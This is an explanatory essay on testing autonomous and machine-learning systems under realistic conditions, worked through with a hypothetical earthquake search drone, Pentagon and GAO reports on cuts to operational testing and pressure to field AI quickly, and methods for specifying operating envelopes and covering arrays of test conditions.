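# Testing autonomous and machine-learning systems under operating conditions, and the shortage of places to do it

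## What it means to test a system under operating conditions

Testing a system under operating conditions means running it where people will use it, or in a close copy of that setting, and recording what it does. Aircraft and radios first go through many laboratory and factory tests, and those results are usually a fair guide to how they will perform under operating conditions. Earlier results are a less reliable guide for systems that act with nobody at the controls and for systems whose behaviour is learned from data. A self-driving car, a military drone, a model that reads chest X-rays or a software agent that operates a computer can do well in its developer's tests and then fail in use for reasons those tests could not have revealed.

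### Basic terms

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in the setting where they use it. A system can pass verification and fail validation because a specification can leave out something that matters. Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation" to describe using part of a data set to adjust a model's settings during training, which doesn't involve users or operating conditions.

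Armed forces divide testing into developmental and operational stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults during design and measure performance against the specification. In operational testing, typical users run the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it serves its purpose. Developmental testing is mostly verification and operational testing mostly validation, though the match is loose. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, while one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. Once it passes both, the service clears it for use. Often some years later, the service declares it fully operational and testing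 ends.

Autonomy and machine learning are different properties, though they often occur in the same machine. A system is autonomous if it acts without continuous human control, and it uses machine learning if engineers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. A vehicle can drive itself by hand-written rules, and a learned model can mark suspicious patches on a scan for a doctor who makes every decision. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the Pentagon's test teams, treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and artificial intelligence as one means of carrying out the task. The difference affects testing because a tester can measure the share of objects that a learned component labels correctly with no particular use in mind, but can judge how effective an autonomous system is only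 for a given mission.

### A search drone at three levels of test

Suppose a fire service wants a drone that finds people after an earthquake. The drone carries an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, and a learned detector marks shapes in the images that look like people. A rule-based route planner steers it over the search area. A satellite-navigation receiver provides the position sent to rescuers with each find, and two firefighters supervise from a van. The drone has to work at noon and at dusk, in clear air and in smoke, over open ground and collapsed buildings, and where walls or hillsides block or reflect the satellite signals. These stated conditions make up its operating envelope.

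The cheapest test runs the detector alone on stored images. An independent team keeps a held-out test set, which is a set of images used only for scoring and never given to the developers. The team scores the detector against ground truth, an independent record of where people were in each image. Suppose the set holds 1,000 images, 200 of which show one person each, and the detector raises 190 alarms. If 171 of those alarms are correct, the detector has found 171 of the 200 people, a recall of 85.5 per cent, and its precision is 171 out of 190, or 90 per cent. A computer can repeat this test exactly in minutes, so the team can compare versions of the detector or split the score by smoke and darkness to find where the detector is weak.

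Now suppose that the detector goes into the air and performs exactly as well as it did in the laboratory. It checks one image a second for half an hour, which makes 1,800 images, and perhaps ten of them show a person. It should catch eight or nine of the ten. But in the laboratory it also raised 19 false alarms on 800 empty images, and at that rate the 1,790 empty images of the flight produce about 43 more. Only about one alarm in six is now real. The detector has not changed. The ground is simply much emptier than the test set was, and a precision of 90 per cent was partly a fact about the test set. (Successive images resemble each other, so real false alarms would come in clumps, but the average stands.)

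Another limit of testing on stored images is that they arrive in a fixed order, regardless of what the detector reports. Choosing different images does not remove this limit. In flight, a false alarm can send the drone down for a closer look, which changes every image that follows.

A test of the whole drone reveals faults that belong to no single part. The team lays out heated dummies at surveyed positions on a closed site, flies the drone over them and compares its reports with the survey. The drone may bank in a gust and blur the image, or the onboard computer may heat up and slow down. Or the detector may find a dummy correctly while the receiver places it forty metres away because signals are bouncing off a wall. Rescuers would then dig in the wrong place, even though every part may have met its own specification. The Department of Defense warns of such failures in systems whose components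 all work. Because a flight takes hours to prepare, these tests produce a much smaller sample, and they cover only conditions that somebody thought to arrange.

Neither the image test nor the flight test involves the firefighters. To include them, the fire service has to run an exercise with volunteers hidden in rubble, busy radios and a crew that has been awake for most of the night. The exercise measures whether the crew finds people sooner with the drone than without it, rather than the share of people detected. The effect of the 43 false alarms depends on how the crew responds to them, which the other two tests could not show. If the crew starts to ignore the alarms, good recall will help little. If it dismisses each false alarm in two seconds, the drone can be useful even with a mediocre detector.

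It is hard to tell from a mission test why a system succeeded or failed. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, an Institute for Defense Analyses paper, compare the problem with working out which players, and which of their habits, win or lose matches for a football team. They also doubt that good overall performance in a limited number of scenarios can validate a system's decision-making. If a crew using a drone finds everyone in three exercises, the drone may be good, or the rubble may have been easy to search.

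The Department of Defense recommends working upward through these levels, from a single component such as a target detector and its camera, through assemblies of components, to the complete platform. It recommends this order because methods that cover huge numbers of cases simplify them, while the most accurate tests cost too much to cover many cases. Testers should therefore use large, inexpensive batches to find where the outcome is in doubt and run the expensive tests there, because a test with a predictable result yields little evidence. If the detector is nearly perfect on stored images taken in clear daylight and nearly useless on those taken in thick smoke, the team should fly in thin smoke at dusk. When the flights contradict the batch results, the cause is usually a faulty assumption behind the batch, which the team corrects before running the batch again.

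This advice is sensible, but if the team uses the cheap image test to decide what to test on the expensive flights, the flights may miss the same conditions that are missing from the image collection. For example, if no stored image shows a person grey with plaster dust, the batch results give the team no reason to put a dusty dummy on the site.

### Locating a fault with the decision loop

The Department of Defense's guidebook offers a scheme for finding where in the drone the trouble began when a mission goes badly. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing issued it in September 2025, mainly for the government's independent test teams. It is about 200 pages long and is advisory. It is a snapshot of current knowledge and is expected to be revised fairly often. It covers military systems that act physically in the world, with or without machine learning, and excludes business software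 and decision aids. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover a fire service's drone, though it would cover a military search drone with the same parts.

The scheme divides an autonomous system's work into a repeating loop of four stages: observe, orient, decide and act.

*Observe* covers the sensors and the processing that turns light, heat and radio waves into data. Testers measure noise, calibration and resolution, and how much each depends on the surroundings. They also check whether the system detects when its sensors are failing. For the drone, they measure how much thermal contrast remains in smoke and check whether the software flags a satellite position that has become unreliable.

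In the *orient* stage, the software interprets fresh data using a stored model of the world and settings that the crew loaded before take-off. It might label a warm patch "probably a person, at this spot". The drone's terrain map may well date from before the earthquake, so tests at this stage vary the stored model and the settings to see how much the mission depends on them.

*Decide* covers choosing what to do next, including how to divide time and energy and resolve conflicts between goals. If the drone has a quarter of its battery left and detects a faint heat trace to one side, it can descend for a second look or finish its search pattern. A tester can observe which it does, but it is often harder to establish whether that choice was correct, because requirements for autonomous behaviour are frequently too vague to test.

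*Act* covers the motors and the radio: how much wind the drone can withstand, whether its controls stay stable, how often parts fail, and whether a usable message reaches the crew.

The drone observes and acts in the physical world, but orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, so simulation can test those two stages over a wide range of cases. The stages depend heavily on one another, however. A delay or miscalibration at one stage can grow as it passes through the rest, so a team that tests each stage with ideal inputs will overestimate how well the whole system performs.

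Haugh and colleagues had proposed a similar division seven years earlier, into perception, reasoning and selection. They added that testers must also distinguish coding errors from inadequate algorithms and bad training data, because each needs a different repair. To do all this, testers need instruments that record the software's internal states during a test. Without such instruments, Haugh and colleagues write, diagnosis is "slow at best and impossible at worst". The four-stage scheme also applies only to software that has stages. If a single network turned the drone's images straight into motor commands, testers would have no obvious place to attach an instrument between orienting and deciding.

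### Why learned components strain older test practice

Testers of older machines could rely on a theory of what happens between test points, but testers of learned components have no such theory. If a wing behaves as the equations of aerodynamics predict at 200 knots and at 300, engineers can be fairly confident about 250, because the same equations cover all three speeds. No comparable equations connect the pixels of an image to a detector's output, and the Department of Defense notes that learned components may have no physical model that predicts their outputs consistently. A detector that finds people in light smoke and in heavy smoke might also find them in moderate smoke, but it might fail there if moderate smoke resembles the fog in a batch of training images that contained nobody.

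Reading a machine-learning system's code cannot make up for what testing misses. A tester can trace the logic of a conventional program, at least in principle, but Haugh and colleagues compare a trained model's output to a hunch because it has no written steps to follow from input to answer. They conclude that the training data itself needs verification and validation, to establish that it represents the conditions the system will encounter in use and that its labels are correct and complete.

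Small changes in the input can also cause disproportionately large changes in the output. The Department of Defense states that small, clever changes by an adversary can easily deceive learned components, though it offers no measurements, and a search drone has no adversary altering its images. One of the department's hypothetical examples is closer to the drone's situation. A vehicle's vision component might learn to react to a certain shade of red instead of to stop signs, and it would pass any test in which the stop signs were the only red things in view. A person detector trained largely on pictures of people in bright clothing could have the same flaw. A change of jacket that a human observer would consider trivial would then determine whether the drone reports a survivor. Given the general warning, testers cannot assume that a detector is free of this flaw, but they would have to measure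 how often it causes errors in a given detector.

The missing operator is a separate problem that comes from autonomy, so a drone built entirely from hand-written rules would have it too. Haugh and colleagues observe that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both on the test range and in the field. A pilot who meets glare that no test covered will turn away and come round again. Because pilots could handle such conditions, the test programme could cover much less than the full operating envelope. Without a pilot, somebody has to test how the system handles glare. The Department of Defense describes this as a shift of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. The two firefighters in the van do not fully reverse the shift, since they can correct only what they notice on a screen in time.

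Finally, the system under test changes. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave unexpectedly, and conclude that developers must keep collecting data, retraining and evaluating. Suppose the drone misses people wrapped in foil blankets, and its developers add pictures of foil blankets to the training data and retrain the detector. Retraining can change how the detector handles every kind of image, so it may get better at finding people in blankets but worse at finding people at dusk. The old test results came from the previous version, so the new one must be tested under the old conditions as well as the new ones. Some systems would also learn during use. The Department of Defense regards any test result for such a system as a snapshot, and gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen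 branches and then avoids all brown surfaces.

The National Academies conclude that the Air Force's established process, which clearly separates developmental from operational testing, fails when applied to AI. This seems right about the sequence, which assumes that a design stays fixed through both phases and needs no testing afterward. Both kinds of test are still necessary, though, because the fire service needs to know whether the detector meets its specification and whether the crew finds people with it.

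The Department of Defense holds that components without a predictive model require comprehensive testing of the whole system. In the same guidebook, it concedes that the situations an autonomous system could encounter are far too numerous to test comprehensively. Its approach is to combine many approximate tests with a few realistic ones and draw conclusions from the combined results, so the quality of the few realistic tests matters a great deal.

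## Why testing falls behind deployment

A realistic test needs time, trained people and access to the system, and organisations often decide to deploy before they have secured all of these. There is an unusually full public record of how this happens at the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published four reports relevant to the problem between December 2025 and October 2026. The causes often occur together but need different remedies, such as a later deadline for a project manager ordered to deliver by spring, or a new hire for a test team in which nobody understands training data.

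### Rewards for fielding quickly

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, launches seven showcase projects, ranging from software agents for battle management to commercial AI models for three million staff. Each project's leader must report progress every month and give a first demonstration with a user within six months. The Pentagon's chief AI office must measure how fast the projects deploy, and it ranks a wider set of AI efforts by speed and impact. Later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions.

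The memorandum sets no corresponding measure of coverage, the share of a system's operating envelope that its tests have sampled. A leader who spends two months on night trials will therefore look slow in the monthly figures. The leader will get credit for the trials only if they later improve the mission results, and may have moved on by then.

Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the department's research and engineering chief, with authority to waive any requirement that is not in statute. He did not list the requirements he had in mind, but he included test and evaluation in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", alongside data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts test rules among the obstacles, though the sentence could also refer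 to obstacles that prevent tests. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he described a team in the same office with the same waiver power, and called barriers in areas including testing "operational risks".

The board cannot waive a law, so which requirements it can waive depends on how the department buys a system. The Pentagon's operational test office has statutory duties toward the largest weapon programmes. Its duties are much less explicit for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding that skips many of the usual steps. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems is only advisory, so a project can ignore it without a waiver.

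The fast track already receives little central scrutiny. In fiscal 2024 the central test office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these projects, but by February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The other 95 or so may still have been tested, because the armed services have their own test organisations. Staff at the central office told GAO they worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid some operational testing, but this does not establish that any service has done so.

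### Too few testers, and too few with the right skills

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Its founders had in mind the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The office's "action officers" each follow a set of weapon programmes, judge whether the testing is adequate and report the results. The office doesn't normally run the tests itself.

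In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or that no law required, and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives his reasons: an internal review had found that such functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. GAO then examined the effects between January and June 2026, using staffing records, interviews with officials and documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which provides the office with analysts and manages its test data. The results appear in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which includes this breakdown of authorised civilian posts (the totals are sums of the rows):

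| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first total is lower than the 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled, that Breaking Defense reports for the period before the cut. Critics in Congress cite the same 126 from GAO's briefing slides. GAO notes that its staffing chart includes administrative staff, which may explain the difference. The office lost about two-thirds of its posts if the lower total is used, and about three-quarters if the higher one is. By January 2026 it had regained 15 posts, ten of them in space and cyber.

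The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office dropped some programmes after cancellations and mergers, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight, so the difference of 92 does not measure how many weapons lost scrutiny because of the staff cut. Even with the shorter list, each post had more to cover. Using the higher baseline, there were about two programmes per post before the cut, nearly six immediately after it and just under four in January 2026. This ratio is crude because not every post belongs to an action officer.

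Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They believed this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to work on the support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made classified programmes harder to follow. GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes, but concluded that they had reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

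The people who described the risk had just seen their own office cut, so they have a motive to stress it, but they are also best placed to notice it. The audit does not identify a weapon that failed in the field because of the cuts. It covers all kinds of weapons rather than AI specifically, and the gap in expertise that Breaking Defense singles out is in electronic warfare.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. Officials at all four agencies and at the Department of Commerce said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. The Pentagon would struggle to measure its shortage because it has not finished defining which jobs belong to its AI workforce. It told GAO in 2024 that it would assign codes to those jobs by September 2026 and would need more money to finish the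 work, but it provided no further information over the next year.

The division that promotes what the Pentagon calls responsible AI, including testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. None of these figures show how many testers can evaluate a machine-learning component. The shortage is credible because so many agencies report it, but nobody has measured its size.

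### Contracts that limit testing, and testers who arrive late

Suppose the fire service from the earlier example buys its search drone under a contract that covers only delivery and repairs. The test team then asks for the detector's confidence scores, a record of the training images and a copy of each new version. The supplier can refuse or charge extra, because the contract doesn't require it to provide them. The team can still fly the drone over dummies, but when it misses one, they may not be able to find out why.

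GAO's review of AI purchases describes a case at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The agency wanted software to help communities plan for disasters, and it used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long to meet its deadline. The existing contract's terms limited what FEMA could ask for. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the supplier to test the product after the award to improve its hazard-planning features. On another project, which assesses disaster damage, FEMA had not obtained the data rights it needed to share the model's outputs with federal and state partners.

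The Pentagon first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to find objects in imagery and video, without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible, according to officials at the agency that runs the programme. The officials later found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. The lack of a specification is also a problem for testers, because it leaves them nothing to verify the system against.

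These cases show that contracts can block testing or make its results hard to use, but they mostly concern buyers' rights. They do not show how often a supplier has refused a military test team access to a model or its training data. The two-month disruption at the operational test office is more direct evidence, because the office's access to data from earlier tests depended on a support contract.

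Many of these problems would be easier to avoid if testers helped plan the purchase. In a December 2025 report on weapon testing, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its major and fast-track programmes largely did not reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. Testers who are involved early can ask for a data-recording port while the aircraft is still being designed, whereas adding one after delivery may require opening the aircraft and renegotiating the contract.

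GAO made 13 recommendations to give developmental and operational testers a say in acquisition strategies, require repeated rounds of testing and bring in users' views throughout. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have had the Navy make formal agreements for user feedback. In its formal response, then, the department mostly agreed about late involvement, but eight months later it had carried out none of the 13, according to a letter of 12 August 2026 from members of the congressional armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

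### Models that change before the tests end

Even with more staff and better contracts, timing would still be a problem. Suppose the fire service needs ten weeks to book a site, recruit volunteers, run an exercise and write up the results, while the developer releases a new detector every month. By the time the report arrives, crews are using a detector two versions newer than the one in the report. The results still apply to the camera, the route planner and the crew's habits, but not directly to the current detector.

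Hegseth's strategy tightens this constraint for the general-purpose models that the Pentagon buys from commercial developers. It calls for arrangements that let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion in future purchases. Security approval, integration and any tests must all fit within those 30 days. The aim does not require every unit to change models every month, but it makes a long evaluation look like a procurement failure, even when the older model works well.

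Traditional schedules were made for technology that changes much more slowly than AI. Officials on Project Linchpin, which builds the Army's shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that five years of development followed by years of maintenance does not suit AI. The National Academies had reached a similar view of the Air Force's test process in 2023. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, partly addresses the problem by repeatedly running leading chat models through the same tests to track their performance and judge whether a new version justifies a higher price.

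Retesting every new version works well when a computer can score the tests in an afternoon. A test that needs aircraft, a stretch of ground and forty soldiers cannot run every month, and even finding a place for it can be hard. A team can save such tests for the versions that changed most, but it then has to rely on the quick tests to identify those versions.

### Ten military projects

GAO's October 2026 study, *Artificial Intelligence*, looks inside individual projects. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one use of AI, including automatic target recognition and software agents. Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI uses across the department by February 2026, so the ten make up less than 3 per cent of the known total. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the survey ran from June to August 2025 and that GAO warned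 against generalising from it. The answers therefore do not show how common a problem is. They also predate the January strategy by several months, so the strategy cannot have caused them.

Officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story. Testers are supposed to look for risks and will usually find some, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The other four projects might be safer or at an earlier stage, or their teams might not have looked as hard.

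Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. This answer is more worrying, because a project has to arrange monitoring in advance by deciding what to record, paying for storage and assigning a team to read the data. Some of the projects were at an early stage, however, and their officials may not have decided yet. Four officials also said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which include verification and monitoring. The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum that does not have the force of a formal instruction.

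The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO recommended giving it a charter and addressing the staffing shortage. The department agreed, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither as of 22 October. In April 2026, the department still had to finish 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

Congress has pressed the department harder over the operational test office's budget than over the AI strategy. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to perform its legal duties. The August letter's signatories argued that the department is not meeting this requirement. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and answer 26 questions within two weeks, and objected that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. In June 2026 the office was analysing its workforce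 and workload in response to an inquiry from Congress.

### Which causes are peculiar to defence

The April review of AI purchases allows a rough comparison between the Pentagon and civilian agencies. Officials at Commerce, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration described the same difficulties as Pentagon officials: scarce experts, unclear data rights, slow purchasing, vague requirements and uncertainty about how to test. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that a contract could take two years to award, so what agencies bought was no longer innovative by the time they signed. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

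GAO's method partly explains this agreement. Its auditors selected the issues that most of the agencies raised and then confirmed them with all five, so they would have excluded a cause specific to one agency. The review is still good evidence that these problems do not come from military secrecy or the nature of weapons.

In guidance issued in April 2025, the White House budget office also advised civil agencies to test an AI product before awarding a contract. For independent evaluations, it advised using data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resembles the data in actual use. Agencies are less consistent in practice. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 after deciding that it improved too little on existing tools to justify its cost. Staff kept no record of the lessons, even though the department had several similar projects.

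Three conditions seem to occur together only in defence. An armed rival is a reason for haste, because a military planner can argue that delay will get soldiers killed, while a civil agency that is late may be embarrassed. Classified work needs secure rooms. The department has also cut its independent office for operational testing while expanding the use of AI.

### Whether to field first or test first

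The main argument for speed is that delay also carries risks. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and maintains that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not behave quite as intended. Soldiers who wait for a better system keep using the old equipment and suffer whatever losses it fails to prevent, but nobody records those losses as a consequence of testing. A fair comparison has to weigh a new system's faults against those of the equipment already in use.

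Advocates of faster deployment can also argue that use exposes conditions no test planner would think of. A fire crew first using an AI system in a collapsed building, for example, would encounter dust-covered survivors, who were missing from the stored images. The Department of War wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback in days and send out corrections faster than an enemy can adapt. Use is often the only way to learn how a crew's habits change over months of working with a new machine.

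A failed trial can be useful. If a search drone flies into a cable during an exercise, the team loses a drone but learns about the hazard before anyone's life depends on it. If a programme punishes such failures, its teams will soon hold their trials in open fields, where there are fewer hazards. But a crash can result from either a good test programme or a reckless purchase. To tell which, a sceptic can reasonably ask whether anyone recorded the drone's internal state, whether the developers repeated the flight after the repair, and whether the service had already ordered 500 more.

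The case for testing first is strongest where failures go unnoticed in use, because even feedback within days is of little use if the people giving it cannot see the error. Testers in a search exercise know where the dummies are, so they can tell when a drone misses one. In a real search, if the drone reports a street clear and the crew moves on, nobody may ever learn that it missed someone. A military target detector can also fail unnoticed.

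A worked example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a sound drone would save four more people a month than crews save without it, and that realistic tests would take six months. There is a one-in-four chance that the drone has a serious fault, in which case it would cost six lives a month because crews trust its false all-clears. Assume that the tests would find and cure the fault, and that after early fielding the developers would cure it as soon as anyone noticed. Fielding at once gains 24 lives over waiting if the drone is sound. If it is faulty, each month before someone notices costs ten lives compared with having a sound drone: the six it loses and the four it fails to save. With a one-in-four chance of a fault, the expected advantage of fielding at once is

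24 − 2.5 × *D* lives,

where *D* is the number of months before anyone notices. If crews notice after two months, fielding first comes out 19 lives ahead. If they take a year, testing first comes out six ahead. The balance tips between the ninth and tenth months. The numbers are invented, and real tests would miss some faults, which helps the case for speed. But the delay in noticing a fault matters as much as the length of the tests, and the slogans on both sides leave it out.

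Critics of the Pentagon's cuts also care about who judges the results. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials acknowledge that shrinking the operational test office could speed up fielding, but warn that it could remove a critical independent check. A project leader whose funding depends on use and mission impact is a poor judge of whether a disappointing trial matters. The action officers' warning about undocumented shortfalls matters for the same reason. A commander might reasonably accept a detector that fails in smoke and keep it away from smoke, but only if the commander knows about the flaw.

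Testing can also speed adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI is based on the idea that trust speeds adoption. Maven is a mixed example, because the program skipped requirements to deliver capabilities sooner and officials have since had to write them.

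The arguments for speed are persuasive for systems whose faults users can see and easily reverse. A staff officer who gets a bad summary from a chat model, for example, can read the original document. The arguments are much weaker for a system that picks out targets, where an error may be invisible to the operator and impossible to undo. Hegseth's strategy applies the same rule about speed to both kinds of system. One of its seven projects gives staff general access to commercial models, and another develops AI agents for decisions that extend to carrying out strikes.

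## Stating the conditions a system must handle

The Pentagon funded Maven at first without well-defined requirements, which left testers nothing to check it against. A fire service would have the same problem if its order for a search drone said only that the drone must find people after an earthquake. Before anyone can test the drone, somebody has to turn that sentence into an operating envelope, which lists the conditions that vary between searches, the values each can take and how often each value occurs. The fire service also has to define success and unacceptable failure under those conditions. Road-vehicle engineers call the envelope the operational design domain, and describe it mostly by weather, geography, time of day, and types of road and traffic.

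### From a mission to a list of factors

The Department of Defense advises test teams to break the mission down into what the system must do, where, when, how and with whom, and then list every input that could affect the result. Its list includes sun angle, wind, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders, radio traffic, enemy actions and the number of friendly units nearby.

The hardest conditions to list are the ones people never need to state. An officer who sends a crew to search the east side of town doesn't tell them to keep clear of the field where the ambulance helicopter lands. Plans for using military equipment traditionally leave out such assumptions because a human operator can infer them, but the people who design or test an autonomous system need them in writing.

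Each item on the list is a factor, and the values it can take are its levels. Some factors have natural levels, such as open ground or collapsed buildings. Others, such as smoke, vary continuously, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers have to divide them into a finite set of values before they can count combinations. Wiesbrock's rule, in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), is to keep dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a level. If the drone finds nearly everyone when visibility is 200 metres and hardly anyone at 80, a single "smoky" level covering both would produce a success rate that is wrong for each. Wiesbrock admits that no team with realistic resources can apply the rule systematically, but it still helps a team decide where finer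 levels are worth the effort.

Next the fire service estimates how often each level occurs. Its logs may show how many past searches took place at dusk, but probably not how many encountered reflected satellite signals, so some of the figures will be guesses. If the service labels these as guesses, a tester can see which conclusions depend on them.

The service should define success in measurable terms. It might require the drone to report at least 85 per cent of the people lying in view, each within five metres of their true position, while covering a hectare in ten minutes. It should set separate limits on unacceptable failures, such as flying into the helicopter's path or marking ground as searched when it was never in the camera's view.

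An average failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group or condition. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway's detector is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. The fire service could likewise set a minimum success rate for searches in thick smoke as well as one for all searches.

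### Requirements that are too detailed or too vague

Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often flawed, though those for a battery or a radio are fairly easy to write. The Department of Defense gives the example of systems engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. They tend to write one of two bad specifications.

Engineers may try to specify a robotic arm's behaviour completely. They write that the arm shall not contact objects, but also that it shall grasp the tool, which is an object. They might fix this contradiction by listing the objects the arm shall not contact. But no list can include everything that may enter the workspace, so an arm that knocks over an unlisted coffee cup still meets its specification. As the engineers add more rules, they take over the decisions that the autonomy was supposed to make, eventually leaving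 its designer with nothing to do.

In the other specification, a reviewer removes each statement about behaviour as untestable or not specific enough. Only a high-level statement remains, perhaps that the arm shall retrieve tools safely. From this, the designer cannot tell what the arm should do when someone reaches in, and a tester cannot decide whether the arm passed.

A drone specification could fail in the same ways. "Descend to 15 metres whenever the detector's confidence is between 0.4 and 0.7" fixes a decision the route planner would otherwise make, and descending may be a bad choice over a burning building. "Investigate possible survivors appropriately" doesn't specify how many faint traces the drone may ignore. A usable requirement might be that, within the stated envelope and on one battery, the drone shall resolve at least nine in ten faint heat traces as a person or not a person,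 and shall return with a tenth of its charge left. The designer can choose how to meet this requirement, and a tester can lay out faint heat sources and count how many the drone resolves.

This follows the department's advice to specify what the system should do and leave the method open, unless the method matters too. For example, a drone that finds everyone by hovering a metre above them has probably used an unacceptable method. The department also recommends stating which decisions belong to the system, checking requirements for conflicts with each other, and writing down the assumed limits on where the system will operate. Narrow limits make a requirement easier to write and test, but a drone specified only for daylight, clear air and open ground would be of little use after an earthquake.

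### Coverage and the growth of combinations

Once the envelope is written down, testers can ask how much of it their tests have sampled. Coverage here means that share. It differs from code coverage, which is the share of a program's instructions that ran during testing. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, ask what perfect code coverage would reveal about a system's response to rare inputs. It would reveal very little about a neural network, because the network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so one image can exercise almost all of the code.

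Take four factors for the drone, each at three levels:

- Light: noon, late afternoon or dusk
- Smoke: none, thin or thick
- Ground: open, damaged street or collapsed buildings
- Satellite signal: clear, reflected or blocked

Four factors with three levels each make 81 combinations. A team that manages two flights a day could fly them all in about six weeks, weather permitting. Ten such factors make 59,049 combinations, and twenty make about 3.5 billion. The Department of Defense says an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. Twenty to twenty-six three-level factors are enough to reach that range.

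Testers can shrink the problem by covering every combination of a few factors at a time. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of levels, so there are 54 pairs of levels to cover. One flight covers six of them, since it sets all four factors at once. Nine flights can therefore cover all 54 if no pair ever repeats, and this plan does it:

| Run | Light | Smoke | Ground | Satellite signal |
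|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | None | Open | Clear |
| 2 | Noon | Thin | Damaged street | Blocked |
| 3 | Noon | Thick | Collapsed buildings | Reflected |
| 4 | Late afternoon | None | Damaged street | Reflected |
| 5 | Late afternoon | Thin | Collapsed buildings | Clear |
| 6 | Late afternoon | Thick | Open | Blocked |
| 7 | Dusk | None | Collapsed buildings | Blocked |
| 8 | Dusk | Thin | Open | Reflected |
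| 9 | Dusk | Thick | Damaged street | Clear |

Each pair of levels from any two columns appears in exactly one row. No shorter plan could cover every pair, because light and smoke alone have nine. Mathematicians call such a plan a covering array. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Thirteen three-level factors have about 1.6 million combinations, but 27 runs are enough to cover every pair of levels.

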